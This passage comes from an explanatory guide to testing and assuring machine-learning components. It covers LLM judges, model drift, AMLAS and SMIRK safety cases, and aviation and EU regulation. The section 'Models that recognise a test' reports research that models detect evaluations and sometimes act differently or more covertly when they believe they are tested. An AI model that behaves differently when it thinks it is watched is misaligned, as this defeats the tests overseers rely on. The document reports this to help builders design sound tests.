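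### Grading and contamination

Ordinary code can compare most of the extracted doses with the pharmacists' lists, but phrases such as "one in the morning, two at night" have many equivalent forms, so developers may ask another language model to judge whether two versions match. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. For each of the 1,492 failing combinations of prompt and model, they then had Claude Fable 5.2 read one answer that the judge had marked wrong, and it considered only about 3 per cent of these answers possibly right. They didn't report the same check on answers that the judge had passed, although wrongly passing a dose is the more dangerous mistake for a dose extractor.

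The judge's errors matter more as the component improves. Suppose 5 of 1,000 lists are wrong, and the judge catches four of them but also fails 1 per cent of the correct lists. The judge then reports about 14 failures, about 10 of which are false. Pharmacists should therefore recheck every reported failure and a random sample of the passes. The judge should preferably come from a different supplier than the component's model, since Kelly and colleagues caution that a judge could be slightly biased towards models from its own supplier.

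People aren't a perfect standard either. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 people graded programming work using the same marking scheme and showed almost no agreement. Extracting doses leaves less room for opinion, and the company can check this by counting how often its two pharmacists wrote different lists.

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, were in the model's training data. The runway detector's engineers can prevent it because they choose the training images, but someone who rents a language model rarely knows what its supplier trained it on. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their prompts private and publish only 112. The company's risk is lower because real clinic letters are confidential and rarely appear on the web. But every test sends the letters to the supplier's computers, so the contract should forbid training on them.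 The company should also draw new letters for each major test.

### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can replace a model but keep its name, which *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls product drift. The paper uses "version drift" for subtler cases in which the supplier keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, for example with new safety filters or default settings. Either kind of drift can alter the dose extractor's output even if the company's own code doesn't change.

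Customers have limited means of noticing when a supplier changes a model. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine suppliers and found that five document a name customers can use to request one fixed version. By contrast, the name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. None of the nine suppliers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they receive is the one in the published safety tests. Such a check is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each version by a code computed from its contents.

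*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 online model services with hourly queries for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes across 29 of them. Of these changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public. Choosing such a model therefore guarantees stability only if the company runs its own copy.

Some changes are harder to detect. For example, a seller could answer one request in ten with a cheaper model, and no single answer would reveal it. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a statistical test that detected this substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test raised a false alarm up to 6.9 per cent of the time when the seller had not substituted a model.

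The company should request a fixed version of the model where it can, rerun a set of known letters every day, and compare each new list with the earlier lists for the same letter. If a letter gave the same list on 50 runs and then a different one on five runs, that is a clear sign that the model has changed. Counting errors on 100 letters isn't sensitive enough. If the error rate doubled from 3 to 6 per cent, the expected count would rise from three to six, but a count of six or more happens about 8 per cent of the time even when nothing has changed. After a real change, the company needs to repeat its tests, just as it does after retraining.

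### Models that recognise a test

A language model can often distinguish a test from real use by the text it receives, whereas the pixels of an approach don't give a runway detector that information. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify 746 records of conversations and computer tasks as tests or real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model tested did best. All of these models predate the current ones, which may well be better at it.

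A model that can tell when asked whether it is being tested may not think of this unprompted or act on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one group changed how often models acted covertly by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. Another group found at most small effects on the answers of models with public weights. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

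Reading a model's written reasoning is only a partial safeguard. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal values of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, whatever the models wrote. The prompt may also affect how much a model comments on being tested. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the model did so most when its prompt described its character as wary of exploitation. The researchers ran each item only once, so this only suggests that builders should test with the exact prompt they will use.

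The effect on dose extraction is probably small, because there is little to gain from reading letters differently in a test. It matters more for a component that can send messages or change records, where the company wants to know how the model behaves when it detects no sign of being watched. In both cases the best defence is to remove clues that reveal a test, such as invented letters about a "Mr Test Patient". A silent trial does this by using real letters that arrive through the normal system, with the usual prompt, so the model's input is the same as in service.

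### Does breadth make a model more robust?

Some developers would argue that general-purpose models are more reliable than all this testing implies. A specialised extractor trained on one hospital's letters may depend on that hospital's layout, much as the pneumonia networks came to depend on which hospital had taken the X-ray. A large language model has processed text in many formats, so a new layout is less likely to cause errors. On this view, broad capability itself protects against conditions that the builder forgot to list.

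Several results support this. Nearly every model solved at least one prompt in almost every family of Humanity's First Exam, whose tasks range from sorting lists to reading charts. Mollick (2026) judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Claude Fable 5.2 comes close to most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Performance on varied work is also rising quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI system at first matched or beat the paid professional on 2.5 per cent of freelance projects in fields from architecture to audio, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 per cent.

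The same sources also contain contrary evidence. Fable 5 still fell short on about 84 per cent of the projects. Mollick calls Fable 5.2's ability "jagged" and finds the gaps harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. A builder can exclude a weakness from the intended use only if someone can describe it. The families with a single failing prompt show that a model can have an ability but not apply it reliably to a slightly different case.

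None of these studies compares a general model with a specialised one on the same unfamiliar inputs, so they can't settle the question. The company can settle it for its own product. Suppose a specialised extractor gets 99 per cent of letters right at the first hospital and 90 per cent at a second, while the general model gets 97 and 96 per cent. If a share s of the letters comes from the second hospital, the general model makes fewer errors when

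0.06 × s > 0.02 × (1 − s)

which means when s is above 25 per cent. The general model is then the better choice for a company that expects to sell widely. But its 96 per cent is a test result from the second hospital, and the company would need another test before quoting a figure for a third.

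## Presenting the evidence to a regulator or customer

The company behind the runway detector now has a domain table, test results, perhaps a few proofs, and figures for its monitor. Different people produced these for different purposes, so a regulator who receives only the reports has to work out whether together they show that the detector is fit for its intended use. An assurance case sets out the reasoning from the evidence to that claim so that the regulator can check it. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

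### The parts of an assurance case

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use a common definition of a safety case, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". It has to show that a system is safe for one application in one environment. For the runway detector, a small piece of the case might look like this:

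| Part | Runway detector |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector fails on fewer than 1 image in 1,000 |
| Context | Daylight, 3 km to 300 m before landing, in the mix of conditions from the domain table |
| Argument | The test images are a random sample of that mix, so the result applies to new images from it |
| Evidence | One random image from each of 2,995 approaches, with no failures (95 per cent confidence) |
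| Stated doubts | The approaches were at only 20 airports, and nobody has relabelled the images that passed |

Developers can easily forget the argument, because a clean test looks convincing without one. The 2,995 passes support the claim only if the sample was random. A reviewer who sees that condition in writing will ask how the company chose the approaches, and given the first doubt, the answer is not entirely reassuring.

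Engineers often draw the many claims in a full case as a tree, using Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim goes at the top, and they break it into narrower claims until each one is supported directly by evidence. They attach assumptions and justifications to the steps that need them.

A claim that depends on several others is less certain than any of them. Suppose a reviewer gives each of five supporting claims a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one claim is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

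### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. It mainly covers models that engineers train on labelled examples before release. At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with their own evidence.

1. **Scoping.** They decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet. A backup that doesn't use machine learning can make these less demanding.
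2. **Requirements.** They turn these into measurable requirements for the model, always including performance and robustness. "Find pedestrians in their correct position" might become a limit on how much larger than the person the predicted box may be. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a component that obeys them and see whether the system is safe.
3. **Data.** They specify what makes the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a kidney-failure model whose training patients were 93.6 per cent male.
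4. **Learning.** They train candidate models, choose one with the internal test data and log the reasons for their decisions.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement by testing or proof, using data that the developers have not seen.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model, test it within the whole system and record the errors they expect.

The pattern for the first stage explicitly assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. If they are wrong, even a flawless AMLAS case will not reveal it. York's researchers have separate guidance for the whole system, called SACE. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS. The system's engineers also have to set the acceptable level of risk, because AMLAS doesn't.

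*Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports that engineers have used the method in healthcare, cars and aerospace. Few of the resulting cases are public, but one from Sweden is available in full.

### SMIRK, a complete public example

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, data and all 34 items of evidence that AMLAS requires. They kept the operating domain very small: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

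When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a version of the YOLO detector decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training data to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes hard for something that isn't a person. The researchers considered this hazard especially hard to control, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can't counteract a sudden needless stop.

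They verified the component on 208,884 simulated images. The people in these images were a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the development data. The table shows four of the requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
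| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of all images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with the anomaly detector meets all the requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences, whereas they apply a limit of 3 per cent in their results table. One of the two figures is presumably a mistake. Under the 1 per cent limit, neither version of the component meets all four requirements.

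The anomaly detector also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 m from 210 to 2,972. Nearly all of the additional misses were of the construction worker. Over all distances, misses of him rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. If the three people appear equally often within 50 m, the component missed the construction worker in more than 8 per cent of his images there, which is above the 7 per cent limit. The anomaly detector was probably never trained on clothes like his, since the people in the development data wore casual or business clothes.

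The researchers looked most closely at the child, whom they called the most troublesome case. But most of the component's failures to detect the child occurred beyond 80 m, outside the range the requirements cover. Another requirement is that the component detect pedestrians whatever their appearance, and a reviewer could reasonably say that its results for the construction worker show it doesn't.

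These misses may matter less than they seem. The camera supplies ten images a second, so a single miss delays braking by a tenth of a second. Borg and colleagues also ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK also correctly ignored the simple shapes in 13 other scenarios. But even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake promptly in fewer than about 11 per cent of cases.

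Two other parts of the case need more support. The 93 per cent requirement comes from a worked example in AMLAS. The researchers tested SMIRK against it in their system tests, but a company would have to derive its own figure from the risk it can accept. The simulator also contains only what someone puts in it, so the only objects SMIRK had to tell apart from people were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, while real roads have signposts, dogs and bin bags. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

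### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Aircraft makers use "development assurance" to mean the confidence that comes from developing software in disciplined, checkable steps, as with DO-178C. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) describes learning assurance as EASA's equivalent for trained components.

EASA and Daedalean worked out its steps in two joint projects. Engineers usually draw classical development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. For a trained component, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe a W:

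1. Engineers write the component's requirements.
2. They collect, label and divide the data.
3. They choose the metrics, candidate designs and tools before training starts.
4. They train models and select one.
5. They evaluate that model on the test set. This is the middle peak of the W.
6. They convert the model to run on the onboard computer.
7. They check the converted model's accuracy, speed and memory use.
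8. They independently check that everyone used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.
9. They verify the component against its requirements.

The W has a second half because conversion can change a network, for example when engineers store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 to save memory. In step 5, Cima and colleagues let engineers evaluate several models on the test set, but only under careful control.

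EASA's objectives for this process cover four matters that earlier sections treated separately:

- **Data.** Developers have to show how they selected, labelled and protected the data, and that the data represent the intended conditions. The ODD provides the framework for choosing them, as Werner and colleagues explain.
- **Generalisation.** They have to show that the model performs as well as promised on inputs it did not see in training.
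- **Robustness.** They have to show that it copes with disturbances and unusual inputs. EASA (2026) suggests asking whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.
- **ODD coverage.** They have to show that the data reach all parts of the ODD.

*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, 2025) reports a criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only empirically and others not at all. Generalisation is an example of an objective they can verify only empirically, since the runway detector's developers would have to rely on tests with held-out landing approaches.

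The objectives also leave a regulator to judge how much evidence is enough. A NASA team (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) compiled a similar list of evidence in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, but deliberately postponed the question of how much evidence a given level of criticality requires.

### Where the aviation rules stand

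EASA has not yet made learning assurance binding. It published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They contain general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025).

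The proposed rules build on Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024. EASA released a proposed Issue 3 in June and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules), and advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent. Issue 2 already covered detectors that help a pilot.

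The planned industry standard for Levels C and D, which the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly preparing as ARP6983 and ED-324, is late. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and the supporting documents and use cases expected in June 2027.

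The 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and it leaves out information security and human factors. The UK's military aviation regulator similarly recommends that early applications use fixed models within a defined ODD (MAA, 2025).

Until the standard appears, a company has to agree with the authority on the evidence for each project, as Collins Aerospace did with the FAA. It would be sensible to do this before filming thousands of approaches, since the authority may want footage from different airports.

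### Cars, medical devices and the EU AI Act

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification for car makers. It supplements two older standards: ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector missing a construction worker because of his clothes. ISO/PAS 8800 applies both ideas to AI components and calls for an assurance argument, so a case like SMIRK's would be a reasonable starting point.

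The FDA relies more on comparison and clinical performance. Most manufacturers of AI devices show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the American market. They typically report sensitivity and specificity on patients who were not in the training data, preferably with breakdowns by hospital, equipment and patient group. The FDA doesn't generally ask for an assurance case, although it has recommended one for infusion pumps. Manufacturers can include a change control plan to cover later updates.

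The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Their data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act leaves providers to set the figures for these requirements.

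The 2026 amendment to the Act postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. They don't apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 requires the EU to take them into account in its aviation rules, and EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response.

### Questions for a reviewer

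Regulators and customers can ask much the same questions. The list below draws on the questions EASA suggests to aviation authorities and on the faults described in earlier sections. A reviewer should ask to see the evidence itself, because a statement that the company "has a process for this" doesn't answer any of the questions.

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| What is the component for, and what must nobody use it for? | A use statement with exclusions that agrees with the manual and the sales material |
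| Where does the required failure rate come from? | A safety assessment showing how many errors the rest of the system can tolerate |
| Would two people agree on whether an input is inside the ODD? | Measurable limits, and the results when two people sorted the same inputs |
| Which parts of the ODD have no test data? | A count for each combination of conditions, with a reason for every gap |
| How often are the labels wrong? | A second, independent labelling of a random sample, including cases that passed |
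| Could the developers have tuned the model to the verification data? | An access log, and the number of versions tested on those data |
| How many independent cases are there? | Results for each approach, patient or site, and the method for choosing them |
| Where does the component do worst? | Separate results for each important condition, with all monitors switched on |
| What exactly has a verifier proved? | The property, the set of inputs and the result from a second tool |
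| Did the company test the version that it will install? | An identifying code for the installed files, and a comparison of outputs on the real hardware |
| What happens outside the ODD? | The monitor's missed and false alarms, and a timed test of the fallback |
| Will people catch the errors that the case expects them to catch? | A trial with planted errors and realistic workloads |
| Which changes would make this evidence out of date? | A list of changes and the tests to repeat after each |
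| What is the best reason to doubt the main claim? | A log of failed tests, rejected explanations and open doubts |

A reviewer who asked about SMIRK's worst condition would have found the construction worker. The words "with all monitors switched on" matter here, because the pedestrian detector alone rarely missed him.

A small supplier may not be able to answer every question in depth, and for a low-risk component it shouldn't have to. EASA wants the effort to match the risk and how much people rely on the output. If someone independently checks every output in full, the tool that produced it may not need qualification.

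### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and are likely to stop once the argument seems complete. She would rather they look for ways the system could be unsafe.

Her concern has a well-known precedent. In 2006, a British military patrol aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe anyway.

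Haddon-Cave nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases, but make them shorter and focused on risks. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who research assurance methods, propose that developers search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they resolved each one. One defeater for the runway detector's test result is that the labels hide failures. The company can resolve it by having someone relabel a sample of the passes.

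This seems better than dropping assurance cases, since a company that submits only test results has the same motive to choose favourable ones, and its reasoning is harder to check. But it works only if someone has a real incentive to find defeaters. The developers want to release the product, so the company should have people outside the team look for defeaters and let the regulator see what they find. The SMIRK researchers, for example, passed their component despite a mismatch between a requirement and the limit they applied, but they published the whole case, so outsiders can find the mismatch.

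Critics also object that companies can present evidence about the development process in place of evidence about performance. A company could complete every step of the W-shaped process, file all 34 AMLAS items and still have a poor detector.

Defenders of process evidence can reply that the value of a test result depends on the process behind it. A test with no failures on 2,995 images is worthless as evidence if the developers trained the network on those images, and only records of who had access to them can rule this out. No feasible test is long enough to show that catastrophic failures are sufficiently rare, so even standards for classical software rely heavily on process.

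The last point is less convincing for neural networks, because reviewers can't read weights the way they read code. The argument therefore has to rely more on measured performance. The ED-324 committee seems to accept this, since it describes its draft as performance-based and goes no higher than Level C.

A reviewer can tell useful process evidence from paperwork by asking which test result would become doubtful without a given document. A missing access log for the verification data would clearly cast doubt on the test results, but a missing forty-page description of the training software might not.
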